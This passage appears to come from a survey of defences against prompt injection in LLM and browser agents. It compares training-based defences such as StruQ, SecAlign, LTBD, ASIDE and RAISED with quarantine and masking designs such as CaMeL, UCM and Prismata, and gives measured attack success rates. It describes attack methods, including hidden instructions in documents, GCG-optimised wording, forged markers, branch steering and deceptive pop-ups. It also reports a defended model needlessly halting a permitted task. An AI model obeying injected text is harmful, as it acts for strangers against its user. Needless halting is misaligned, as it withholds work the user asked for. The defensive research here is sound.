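The injection detector worked best on the attacks that failed, probably because blatant injections are easy for a model both to recognise and to refuse. A filter built on the detector's signal would do worst on the attacks that succeed.

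The role probe did better on successful attacks. This extends Ye and colleagues' correlation to newer models, although Gupta and Tembey measured resemblance to system text rather than user text. They had also replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that sounded more authoritative, which alone could have raised the role scores. The replacements are a serious concern for Gemma, where they made up 234 of the 569 successes. On Qwen they made up only 53 of 800, yet the role probe's advantage on successful attacks was larger, so the replacements probably don't explain most of it.

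### Correct source, wrong priority

The competing explanation is that a model registers where text came from but does not give that text lower priority than the user's request. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the agent does the same thing in either case.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found some support for the priority explanation. Probes detected conflicts between system and user instructions early in a model's processing, but the model did not resolve them consistently.

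Kariyappa and Suh examined the written reasoning of three models to find where they failed. A model has to identify the relevant instructions, resolve any conflict between them, and then produce an answer that respects the result. The researchers set a system instruction against a later user request, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. On conflicts over formatting and wording, Qwen3.6-35B mostly failed to resolve the conflict when the two instructions were close together. As the distance grew, it more often failed to mention the system instruction. On security-related conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly at the last step. In one example of such a failure, a model wrote in its reasoning that the answer must not contain a secret code, then included the code in its answer.

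In another test, the researchers told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English and then asked for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when they asked it only to check for a conflict, it found the conflict almost every time at every distance tested. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that models that followed an injection in a web page could usually detect it when detection was their only task.

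These results fit the priority explanation well, with three reservations. Kariyappa and Suh studied conflicts between system and user messages, in which neither message is disguised as coming from another source. They also count attributing an instruction to the wrong source as a failure to resolve the conflict, so that category includes role confusion. Finally, a model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of what it computes.

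Three experiments would help to separate the explanations.

| Experiment | Expected result if the model misreads the source | Expected result if it misjudges the priority |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the true tag during successful attacks | The probe mostly fails | The probe mostly succeeds |
| Edit the hidden states so that injected text registers as tool output | Attacks mostly stop | Little changes |
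| Train the model to rank tool output lower, leaving the role reading as it was | Little changes | Attacks mostly stop |

The first experiment needs a probe trained on text that sounds like a user, for the reason given above. Russinovich's edits are close to the second experiment, and the results point to misreading on gpt-oss-20b and priority on Qwen3-30B. Dong and colleagues added cautious reasoning, which resembles the third experiment, but it may have made the model wary of anything that looked like a command. None of these studies ran all three experiments on the same model and attacks. The evidence suggests that the explanation varies between models, and perhaps between attacks on one model.

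For someone writing a context builder, it matters whether a model acts on untrusted text because it mistakes the source or despite recognizing it. If the model mistakes the source, marking the text throughout, as datamarking does, at least addresses the right problem. If it already recognizes the source, a clearer mark will add little, and the fix has to come from training or from controls outside the model.

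### Text that changes the size of the task

Both explanations assume that the page's instruction competes with the user's. The hidden sixth problem in Howard's algebra quiz did not compete with the user's instruction, because it looked like part of the task.

The same PDF contained other hidden instructions for AI readers to name their provider and version and to deal with a request for a cryptographic signature. Claude and Codex did neither. The file also stored two of the visible questions in reverse order, but both assistants answered them in the printed order. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as part of the document, not as instructions. Claude pointed out that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Neither assistant added a sixth problem when given the quiz without hidden text.

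Howard recorded only one run per assistant for each version, but the results show that an assistant can identify where text came from, refuse the commands in it, and still let it enlarge the task. In the terms used earlier, *f*(*u*, *p*) was "the questions in this quiz", and the user's request did not specify how many there were, so the number depended on the document. A trust label would not have helped, because the sixth problem was data, and the task was to work through data of that kind.

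An unwanted algebra solution wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. The same behaviour would be more serious in an agent told to pay every invoice on a page or order everything on a shared list. A visibility filter would have removed Howard's sixth problem, but it would keep an extra invoice that a stranger had added in plain view. The user can reduce this risk by stating the task's limits, such as the number of invoices or the total to spend, so that these don't depend on what the page contains.

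## Training models to respect the boundary

A trust label protects an agent only if the model does not follow instructions in text marked untrusted, a condition that Dongol's proof leaves open. Developers try to meet this condition by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Some teach the model to rank the sources of its instructions. Others train it on data that contains injections, or change the numbers that represent untrusted words. The newest approach trains the model to act as it would have without the injection.

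### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. Operating systems give ordinary programs fewer rights, and the paper proposes ranking sources of text in a similar way, so that a model follows the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict. OpenAI's message roles use such a ranking, with tool output at the bottom.

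Each training example is an artificial conflict, such as a tool result that contradicts a rule in the system message, and the desired answer follows the system message. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the original work used three instruction levels and trained GPT-3.5 in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the desired answers. In reinforcement learning, it generated its own answers, and training made the better-rated ones more likely.

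Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a newer version of this training from OpenAI. They train GPT-5 Mini by reinforcement learning while a program generates new attacks. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model also reached the ceiling of an internal test of injections against agents, though that test used a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues warn that a model can learn to refuse too much instead of learning the ranking, but their model became more helpful on general safety tests.

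At run time, the context builder only has to give each piece of text the right role, but a mistake does more harm after this training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained on roles gives extra weight to anything under a privileged tag. A page pasted into the user's message therefore gains influence from the training that should have limited it. The ranking also applies only when instructions conflict, so it does not protect against text like the hidden problem in Howard's quiz.

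### Training on injected data

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, use only two ranks, instruction and data. They began with a public set of instructions, each with its data and a good answer, and left half of the examples unchanged. In the rest, they added an unrelated instruction from the same set to the data, sometimes with imitation boundary markers around it. The desired answer still responds only to the original instruction. If *x* is the whole input and *y*⁺ is that answer, training minimises

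−log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*)

which is the same as making *y*⁺ as probable as possible.

The context builder must pass the instruction and the data separately to a program that joins them with reserved tokens. The program first deletes the reserved strings from the data, repeating until none remain. Approximate copies get through, but the model reads them as ordinary text. In tests on two models with 7 billion parameters, the most effective approximate copy succeeded 96% of the time before training and 1% afterwards. StruQ therefore largely removed a weakness that Choi and colleagues later found in other models.

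The success rate of every handwritten attack fell to 2% or less, and the quality of ordinary answers changed little. Attacks written by GCG, an automated search that uses the model's internal calculations to optimise their wording, still succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced this weakness to what StruQ optimises. A language model can give a vast number of answers, so making one good answer more probable may hardly affect the bad one. SecAlign therefore adds *y*⁻, an answer that obeys the injection, to each training example. The usual loss for such examples, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is

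−log σ(β[log(*p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − log(*p*(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*))])

Here *p*₀ is the model before training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's preference for *y*⁺ over *y*⁻ grows beyond what it was before training. The context builder does much the same work as in StruQ.

SecAlign reduced the success rate of the strongest attack in its own tests to 8% on Llama 3 8B, although its training included only two simple kinds of attack. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) later tested the released StruQ and SecAlign models on more varied tasks, with less favourable results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the GCG attack's success was above 0.80 against StruQ on both benchmarks and 0.72 against SecAlign on one of them.

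GCG needs access to the model's weights, which someone posting a comment on a web page usually doesn't have for a commercial model. But the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues used the agent's responses instead, and almost always succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a larger successor to SecAlign.

### Learned boundary markers

*LTBD*, published in October 2026, adds four tokens that mark the start and end of the trusted instruction and the start and end of the untrusted data. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up before doing anything else. LTBD trains only the embeddings of the four new tokens and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

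The training set has about 51,000 examples. Half stay unchanged, and the others receive one of three kinds of attack if they have any data to alter. The unmodified model supplies both answers: *y*⁺ is its response to the clean input, and *y*⁻ is its response to the attacked one. The loss combines StruQ's objective with a preference term like SecAlign's:

−log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) − λ log σ(β[log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*)])

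The constant λ sets the weight of the preference term, which applies only to attacked examples.

At run time, the context builder puts the learned tokens around the user's request and the page. This requires loading new embeddings into the model, so the method suits open models better than models available only through a company's interface.

The researchers tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the table, the first two results columns are for the most successful of three common attacks on AlpacaFarm, a set of short instruction-and-data tasks. The forged-marker column shows the worst result from five patterns that imitate LTBD's own markers. CyberSecEval2 is a separate benchmark with its own attacks.

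| Model | No defence | LTBD | LTBD, forged markers | LTBD, CyberSecEval2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.3% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5% | 0.00% | 0.48% | 7.3% |
| Falcon3 7B | 89.9% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.8% | 0.00% | 0.48% | 12.7% |

If the test used the same 208 items as StruQ's, 0.48% means one successful attack. The defended model's ordinary answers were at least as good as the undefended model's in six of eight comparisons.

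The forged-marker test shows only that LTBD resists the kinds of forgery it was trained on, because the training data contained the same five patterns. The attack set leaves out GCG and other searches that optimise wording against the trained markers, as well as attackers who revise their text after each failure. Even without such attacks, the attack success rate reached 12.7% on CyberSecEval2, compared with 50.9% for the same model without a defence.

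### Different embeddings for data

StruQ and LTBD mark only the edges of the untrusted text, whereas *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks every token. It rotates each data token's embedding by a quarter turn, taking the numbers in pairs and changing each (*a*, *b*) to (−*b*, *a*). The rotation preserves the distances and angles between these embeddings, so the relations between words are kept.

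Training uses standard fine-tuning to raise the probability of the reference answer, on 51,800 ordinary examples of instructions, data and answers, with no attacks. The context builder must then supply a role for every token, and the model's software must apply the rotation. An attacker who writes part of the page cannot change these roles, because they are not part of the text. This is close to the separate channel that Hines and colleagues wanted, although the model still processes instructions and data together after the embedding step.

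The researchers measured separation by putting an unrelated instruction either among the trusted instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction when it is trusted and ignores it when it is in the data. ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than ordinary fine-tuning with boundary tokens, across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% in one set of text injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% in another. The reduction varied widely between models. In the second set, the rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3 8B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% on Llama 2 7B.

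Another experiment supports the claim that the embeddings cause the improvement. When the researchers gave the injected words their normal embeddings and changed nothing else, the model carried out almost twice as many injections. All these tests used a single exchange, whereas a browser agent accumulates many pages and actions in its context.

### Learning the boundary or learning the attack

StruQ, SecAlign and LTBD put injected instructions only in the data, in both training and testing. A model could therefore do well by recognising what attacks look like or where they usually appear, without using the boundary.

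In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy and tested it with a system message that said when to refuse a request. They added a sentence cancelling that rule, either in the user's message, which had no authority to cancel it, or in the system message, which did. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time with the sentence in the user's message and 99.2% with it in the system message, compared with 100% and 74% before fine-tuning. Training had made the model less sensitive to which message contained the sentence, apparently because it had learned to disregard the sentence wherever it appeared. The test used only 50 samples.

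Researchers trained Llama 3 8B on examples without attacks and found that it learned two shortcuts. The model identified instructions partly by the type of task. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its outputs hardly changed. It also gave priority to text near the beginning of the input. In one test, adding a few harmless sentences before the main instruction cut the model's accuracy from 100% to below 50%. This matters for agents because their system messages often begin with general guidance.

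*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in StruQ and SecAlign models. The researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and checked whether the model answered both. In the Llama test, the second question was in the data section, where these models had learned to ignore instructions, so a missing answer there may be correct behaviour. The Mistral test is more informative because both questions were in the instructions. On general-knowledge questions, the StruQ version of Mistral gave no usable answer to 2.4% of the first questions and 62.2% of the second. For SecAlign, the rates were 1.1% and 89.6%. Both models had apparently learned to treat later text as untrusted.

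One remedy is to vary the training examples. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) puts the injection at a random position in the data. It also uses the original model's own responses as the desired and undesired answers, so that training changes less of the model's other behaviour. Wang and colleagues added examples with the system and user contents swapped, and their model then resisted 96% of attempts to extract the system message, up from 33%. They still consider this a patch, because a model can find other shortcuts.

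They prefer to strengthen the signal that distinguishes the roles. A model gives each token a position number, and they left a gap of several hundred between the numbers of the last system token and the first user token. This raised resistance to the same attacks from 33% to 62% without any swapped examples. Training the embeddings of the boundary tokens raised it only to 35%.

That last result seems at odds with LTBD, which relies on trained boundary tokens. LTBD did show that placement matters. On Llama 3.1, using only the first term of the loss, attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time with all four tokens at the start of the input and 0.48% with them at the boundaries. But LTBD's training used attacks much like those in its tests, while Wang and colleagues used none, so LTBD's tokens may partly teach the model to spot attacks. Moving the injected instruction into the trusted section and checking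 that the model obeys it would help settle whether they do. ASIDE's separation score includes that check, and its training contained no attacks, so it is the best evidence here that a model can learn the boundary itself.

### Matching the model's behaviour without the injection

A model can also become too reluctant to use untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an agent to change a password, and the website emails a verification code that the agent has to read and enter. *RAISED*, published in October 2026, reports that a model trained with an earlier defence stopped at this step and asked the user for the code, even though the user had told it to finish the task alone. The researchers chose such cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

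In RAISED, the original model first creates its own training data. It generates small simulated tasks with working tools, solves them, and writes injections for some of the tools' outputs. Many tasks require it to follow legitimate guidance in a tool's output, and some of that guidance is written to resemble an injection. The researchers kept 10,000 solved tasks for each model.

A copy of the model then trains on these tasks, half of them with injections. At each token *i* of the original solution, let *qᵢ* be the original model's probabilities for the next token after the clean text *hᵢ*. Let *hᵢ*′ be the same text with or without the injection. Training minimises

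Σᵢ KL(*qᵢ* ‖ *p*(· | *hᵢ*′))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The copy thus learns to continue as the original would have done on the clean text. This resembles the relaxed form of noninterference, since the legitimate parts of the tool's output can still affect the action. The context builder supplies no special marker, but it should deliver pages as tool output, because that is where the injections were during training.

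The next table compares RAISED on AgentDojo with two kinds of marking and with SecAlign++, the recipe behind Meta-SecAlign. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack present.

| Defence | Gemma 4 12B | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% / 84.5% | 11.7% / 48.5% | 5.8% / 88.7% |
| Task repetition | 34.1% / 83.5% | 6.3% / 44.3% | 3.8% / 89.7% |
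| Delimiting | 43.9% / 80.4% | 11.4% / 47.4% | 0.9% / 89.7% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% / 77.3% | 4.0% / 50.2% | 1.9% / 88.7% |
| RAISED | 1.0% / 83.5% | 0.5% / 50.2% | 0.9% / 87.3% |

On Gemma and Nemotron, RAISED was far more effective than either kind of marking. On Qwen, delimiting protected the agent as well as RAISED did, without any training, and the agent completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks. A builder using a model that already resists injections should therefore test a simple mark before training the model further.

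RAISED had small and mixed effects on other ordinary work. On a test of multi-step tool use, Gemma scored 57.2% with RAISED, 57.0% without a defence and 33.0% with task repetition. Nemotron's score on a different tool test fell from 46.2% to 42.7% with RAISED. Longer training with SecAlign++ lowered attack success on Nemotron from 4.0% to 0.7%, but it also cut the model's score on short programming problems from 64.6% to 13.4%.

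Much of RAISED's advantage seems to come from its training examples. When the researchers trained Gemma on the same self-generated tasks with DPO instead of RAISED's objective, it completed 82.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, close to RAISED's 83.5% and well above SecAlign++'s 77.3%. When they kept RAISED's objective but stopped steering the tasks towards useful guidance, it completed 80.8%.

These results cover only attacks that were not adapted to the defended model. The researchers also tried an automated adaptive attacker, but against most of the defended models it never found a successful attack to improve on. They do not count this as evidence of resistance, and robustness to adaptive attacks remains an open question.

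None of the results cited here come from an agent operating a real browser. The figures for StruQ, SecAlign, LTBD and ASIDE come from short text prompts, as do the studies of shortcuts. RAISED's come from simulated tool outputs, some of which stand in for emails or web content. Web pages add a difficulty missing from these tests, because a single line of an accessibility tree can mix trusted and untrusted text. A context builder could assign each part of that line its own role for ASIDE, but ASIDE was tested only on prompts that clearly separate instructions from data.

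## Withholding untrusted regions from the deciding model

An agent's software can withhold untrusted text from the deciding model, the model that chooses the agent's actions, instead of only labelling it. The deciding model then cannot follow instructions in that text, however persuasive they are, because it never receives them. However, many tasks need information from the withheld text.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a shopkeeper, Bob, who tells his agent to copy a customer's review word for word into a product's Description field. The page contains the review, an advertisement, and an editing form with Title and Description fields. The review includes an instruction to paste it into Title instead.

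An attacker could interfere at two points. The agent first chooses an action, and the review might make it choose the Title field instead of Description. The agent then locates the chosen field on the screen, a step researchers call grounding. A misleading advertisement might make it click Title even after it has correctly chosen Description.

### The quarantined-model pattern

As *CaMeLoT* (2026) recounts, Willison proposed in 2023 splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model plans and acts but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that cannot act. This protects the agent's control flow, meaning which actions it takes and in what order, but not its data flow, meaning the values those actions use. For example, an injection in an email might be unable to add a step to the plan but could still make the quarantined model return the wrong reply address.

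CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also protects the data flow. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model to extract values from untrusted text. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the tags against a policy before calling a tool.

In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a message's recipient address comes from the text of an untrusted email. The address stays marked as untrusted wherever the program uses it, so a policy could stop the message. The paper also proves that changing untrusted data cannot change any value that tests as trusted, a property called noninterference. Ordinary software enforces CaMeL's tags, so they work even if a model would ignore them.

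If Bob's shop had a tool for setting a product's description, CaMeL would suit his task well. The program would get the review's text from the quarantined model and pass it to that tool, and nothing in the review could make the program call a different tool. But a browser agent usually has to click and type. The same click might open a menu, save a form or delete a product, depending on what is on the screen, so a policy cannot be based on the click alone.

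### Planning without seeing the screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. Choudhary and colleagues call the result CaMeL-CUA. Its planning model writes the whole program before the agent looks at anything, so the program needs a branch for every situation the model can foresee, such as a cookie notice or a missing button. At each decision point, a quarantined model describes the screen, another call checks the description against a prediction, and the interpreter uses the result to select a branch.

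These plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Planning without seeing untrusted content also made the agent much less capable. Without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 automatically scored tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. With the defence, it completed 28% of those tasks on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

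For Bob's task, the program would find the review, read it, find the Description field, click it and type, and the review could not add a step. But the quarantined model would look for the field on a screen that also showed the review and the advertisement, and either could mislead it. Choudhary and colleagues showed this weakness on a forum where the agent's task was to upvote a post. Text planted on the page made the agent click another post's downvote button in four of five runs, even though the program ran exactly as written.

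An attacker can also influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the plan's ordinary step for handling such notices led the agent to the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screenshot with the DOM and asking a second model to confirm the first model's report. Neither check reliably stopped the attacks.

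*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested 74 attacks of this general kind. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against CaMeL-CUA and 90.5% against an agent with no fixed plan. The paper's own system, COBRA, sets limits on each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. The limits cover which sites the branch may contact and, where possible, which requests it may send and what values those requests may contain. Software between the browser and the network then checks every request.

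COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the full benchmark, but its designers built each group of attacks around one of COBRA's own protections. In Bob's case, the limits could require the product's title to stay the same when the agent saves the form, so clicking the wrong field would do no lasting damage.

That check needs a description of the site's requests and their fields, which most sites do not publish. Without one, COBRA checks only which site a request goes to. Zingrillo and colleagues tested this on WASP, a benchmark that plants injections in test copies of websites. All 14 attacks that misused another function of the same site succeeded without a description, and none succeeded with one. COBRA also cannot check the meaning of free text, so it would not detect insults in the review Bob published.

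### Placeholders and typed questions

A planning model that receives none of the page has to guess at its menus, buttons and field names, although strangers rarely write those parts. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, UCM, that hides only the untrusted parts. The deciding model receives the rest of the page and chooses one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does. UCM can hide a single review, whereas Chrome's design withholds whole iframes.

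In the main version of UCM, the site owner adds an attribute to every element that holds untrusted content. When the page loads, a script replaces the content of those elements with placeholders, each with a descriptive name and a number. The script also watches for elements that appear later, such as newly loaded comments.

If the deciding model needs information from a placeholder, it asks a quarantined model a question and specifies the type of answer. The answer can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one of up to ten listed options. For numbers, the deciding model must also set a minimum and maximum. The quarantined model reads the hidden element and replies. Software passes on the reply only if it fits the type, and a reply such as "true" or "4" cannot contain an instruction to use a different field.

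For Bob's task, the deciding model would see the form and a placeholder for the review. It could query whether the review was positive but not obtain the text, because free text is not an allowed type. In UCM's optional fallback for such tasks, the agent marks the task as unsolvable, and the quarantined model may then return text if the user approves it. The user sees the question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, which they can edit.

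The fallback works poorly for Bob because the approved text enters the deciding model's context. Bob asked for an exact copy, so he might reasonably approve the whole review, including the instruction about the Title field. The deciding model would then read the instruction that UCM was meant to keep from it. If Bob deleted the instruction instead, the copy would no longer be exact.

#### Effect on ordinary tasks and on attacks

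Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a shop, a bank and an email service, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half the tasks required untrusted content. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. A task typically cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much with masking, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks cost less, perhaps because masking removed clutter from the page.

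The researchers also tested the agents on 41 kinds of task in GitLab, a real platform for software projects. The agents completed most of them with typed answers alone. Four kinds were impossible this way because they required names, email addresses or file contents from masked elements. With the user-approved fallback, the agents did as well as they had without masking.

Those tests contained no attacks. For a separate security test, the researchers strengthened WASP's attacks because the originals no longer worked on recent models. They changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the text containing the injection, and had another model rewrite some of the attacks. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 without a defence, 8% with a warning in its instructions, and 0% with UCM.

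With only 12 attacks, 17% is about two successes, so the measured improvement over the undefended agent is small. The stronger argument for UCM is its design. If the software masks every untrusted element and the answers have narrow types, an injected sentence cannot reach the deciding model, however it is worded.

### False answers of the right type

An attacker can still make the quarantined model give a wrong answer. Software can check that the answer is either "true" or "false", but checking whether it is correct requires reading the same untrusted text.

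Suppose Bob's product has several reviews, and he asks the agent to publish the one that mentions a waterproof lining. The deciding model sends the quarantined model a true-or-false question about each placeholder and stops at the first "true". An attacker's review that never mentions the lining could still make the quarantined model answer "true". The agent would then choose that review, even though it followed Bob's request correctly given the information it had.

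Nikolić and colleagues looked for attacks of this sort on GitLab, assuming that the attacker fully controlled the quarantined model's answers. Most of the attacks they found only made the agent fail or repeat its work. In two more serious attacks, the attacker could make the agent invite a colleague to the wrong project or add the wrong person to the intended project. Both required the attacker to predict the user's task. The second also required an account name that would appear in the agent's search and mislead the quarantined model.

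The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one "true" answer as a sign of tampering. This would work when only one answer can be right, as with a project's name. It would be less useful for Bob, since two honest customers might both mention the lining.

UCM limits the damage when an answer depends on many pieces of text, such as reviews. It sends each review to the quarantined model separately and carries nothing over between them, so an instruction in one review cannot change the answers about the rest. To distort an average, an attacker would have to control many reviews.

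### Finding every untrusted region

UCM's guarantee covers only the elements that the software masks. If the software misses the element containing the review, the deciding model reads the instruction as it would on an undefended page. The strict answer types don't help in that case because the text never went through the quarantined model.

#### The honest owner

Nikolić and colleagues assume that the site's owner does not put attacks in the parts of the page that the owner controls. They argue that half of internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations, and that visiting a malicious site is unsafe with or without an agent. They suggest using UCM on a list of trusted sites and weaker defences elsewhere.

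The assumption that the site owner can be trusted is reasonable for a large shop or forum, where an attacker is more likely to post a review than to take over the site. It is less convincing for the rest of the web. Browsers normally prevent a malicious page from reading a user's email on another site, but an agent that obeys the page could open the email itself. In Khodayari and colleagues' survey, site operators had placed most of the instructions, though often only to keep bots away. UCM would not remove any that appeared in the owner's own text.

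An honest owner can also publish text written by a stranger. Once Bob's agent has copied the review, the review's text appears on the shop's product page as the official description, which the researchers give as an example of trusted content. A customer's agent protected by UCM would therefore read the instruction that Bob's agent never saw, unless the shop changed the label when it copied the text.

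#### Labelling pages automatically

Most sites do not label their content for agents, so the researchers also tested whether a language model could label it. The page's text would expose that model to the same injections, so they replaced the text with a note of its length and removed identifying details from links and images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the remaining structure and a description of the site, and returned CSS selectors, patterns that pick out elements by tag, class or other attributes.

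The researchers compared the results with labels they wrote by hand, grouping elements with the same tag and class. The table adds a calculated column showing the share of truly untrusted groups that the model missed.

| Website | Correctly masked | Masked unnecessarily | Missed | Missed, out of untrusted groups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | about 6.9% |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
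| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | about 10.5% |

The three published percentages for each site add up to about 100%, so their total includes groups that the model masked unnecessarily. The last column excludes those groups, so its rates are higher. A group might contain one element or every comment on a page, so the rates do not show how much text remained visible. An attacker can still reach the deciding model through a single missed group that strangers can write to.

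Unnecessary masking is a smaller problem, because the agent can still send questions about a masked element. It could still make a task harder, for example if the model masked the labels on Bob's form.

#### The effect of one wrong label

To test the effect of a labelling error, Nikolić and colleagues deliberately left one element unmasked in their WASP test, the issue description that contained the attacks. Attack success rose from 0% to 6% (±5 percentage points), compared with 17% (±8) for the undefended agent and 8% (±8) for the agent with a warning.

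The researchers think the agent may have resisted because its instructions still warned it about malicious web content, so the low rate does not mean that UCM tolerates errors well. With one wrong label, the agent relied on that warning, and adaptive attacks have repeatedly defeated similar protection. The test also used only 12 attacks, too few to show whether masking with one wrong label is safer than a warning alone.

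### Limiting both text and controls

*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that derives labels for each task without help from the site's owner. The system removes untrusted text that the task does not need. It also blocks unneeded buttons and fields, so that an injection in the remaining text has fewer ways to do harm.

The meaning of a button, link or field often depends on its place in the page. For each of these controls, Prismata therefore gives a language model only the user's task and the path through the DOM from the top of the page to the control. The model then decides whether the task requires the control. On Bob's page, the review is not on the path to the Title field, so it cannot influence the decision to block that field.

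Some controls do have untrusted text on their path, such as a reply button inside a review. For these, Prismata shows a labelling model the path one level at a time. If a heading or class name indicates that reviews come next, the model marks everything below that point as untrusted before seeing any of it. An element can never be more trusted than the element that contains it. Villa and colleagues based this rule on the Biba model, a 1977 scheme for preventing less trusted data from corrupting more trusted data.

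A third model receives only the user's task and selects the content sources that the task requires. For Bob's task, Prismata could remove the advertisement and keep the review as read-only text. Ordinary software then edits the accessibility tree given to the agent and rejects any action on a blocked control.

Unlike UCM, Prismata lets the deciding model read the review, including its instruction. If Prismata blocks the Title field, the instruction has no effect on that field. If Prismata allows both fields because they belong to the same form, the review could still lead the agent to use Title. Choudhary and colleagues object more generally that permission to use a control does not establish whose text may determine when the agent uses it.

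#### Residual cases

Prismata has no structural protection when untrusted text lies on the path to a control and there is no warning earlier on the path. To estimate how often this happens, Villa and colleagues examined 5,664 pages, half from Common Crawl and half from recordings of people doing tasks on websites. Language models identified 90,408 paths to untrusted content. Of these, 1,086 (1.2%) led on to a control, and 94 of those (0.10% of all paths) had no earlier warning.

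Ordinary links made up 79 of the 94. Opening a link should not change anything on the server if the site follows web standards, so the researchers exclude these and arrive at 15 cases, or 0.017%.

The percentages are small partly because their denominators include all the untrusted text that leads to no control. Among the 1,086 paths that did lead to a control, 8.7% gave no warning. The 94 cases amount to about one for every 60 pages, and the 15 cases to about one for every 380. An attacker who knows of such a place can choose to post there, but can mislead the labelling model only about controls below the injected text.

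#### Measured protection

Villa and colleagues tested Prismata on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working test websites, using GPT-5.4-mini as the agent. They added three kinds of malicious pop-up and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked on or filled in the injected content.

| Pop-up | Attack success, without / with Prismata | Task success, without / with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
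| Offers a false shortcut | 63.9% / 2.1% | 11.2% / 24.4% |
| Falsely reports that the task is complete | 92.5% / 0.0% | 2.3% / 24.8% |
| Tells the agent to abandon its instructions | 100.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 19.9% |

With Prismata, average attack success fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. Adaptive versions of the attacks, tested on 20 tasks, succeeded 65% to 100% of the time without Prismata and never with it. Without an attack, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it, a relative drop of about one ninth. Prismata raised the total cost of running the models on the 20 tasks by 47%, even though it reused many of its earlier labels.

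These results are good evidence that Prismata can remove unwanted pop-ups, but weaker evidence about a case like Bob's, where the attack is in text that the task requires. Villa and colleagues also used WASP's original attacks, but even without Prismata, only one of 21 succeeded under one of the two attack goals, so there was almost nothing for Prismata to prevent.

Villa and colleagues measured labelling accuracy by comparing six models' labels with an expert's on 20 pages. For each model, the expert would also have allowed more than 93% of the elements it left available. GPT-5.4-nano had the best rate, 98.7%, but removed about 17% of what the expert would have kept. The pages contained no attacks, and the researchers note that one wrong label on an important control could still let an attack through. Prismata handles only text, so it does not protect agents against altered images.

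### Fixing the use of an answer before reading it

In UCM, the deciding model receives each typed answer and can respond to it in any way. Secure-CUA, which Choudhary and colleagues published in October 2026, makes the model decide beforehand how it can respond. At each step, before the system reads any of the hidden text, the model writes a short program that specifies which questions to send, what type each answer must have, and how each answer may affect the next action.

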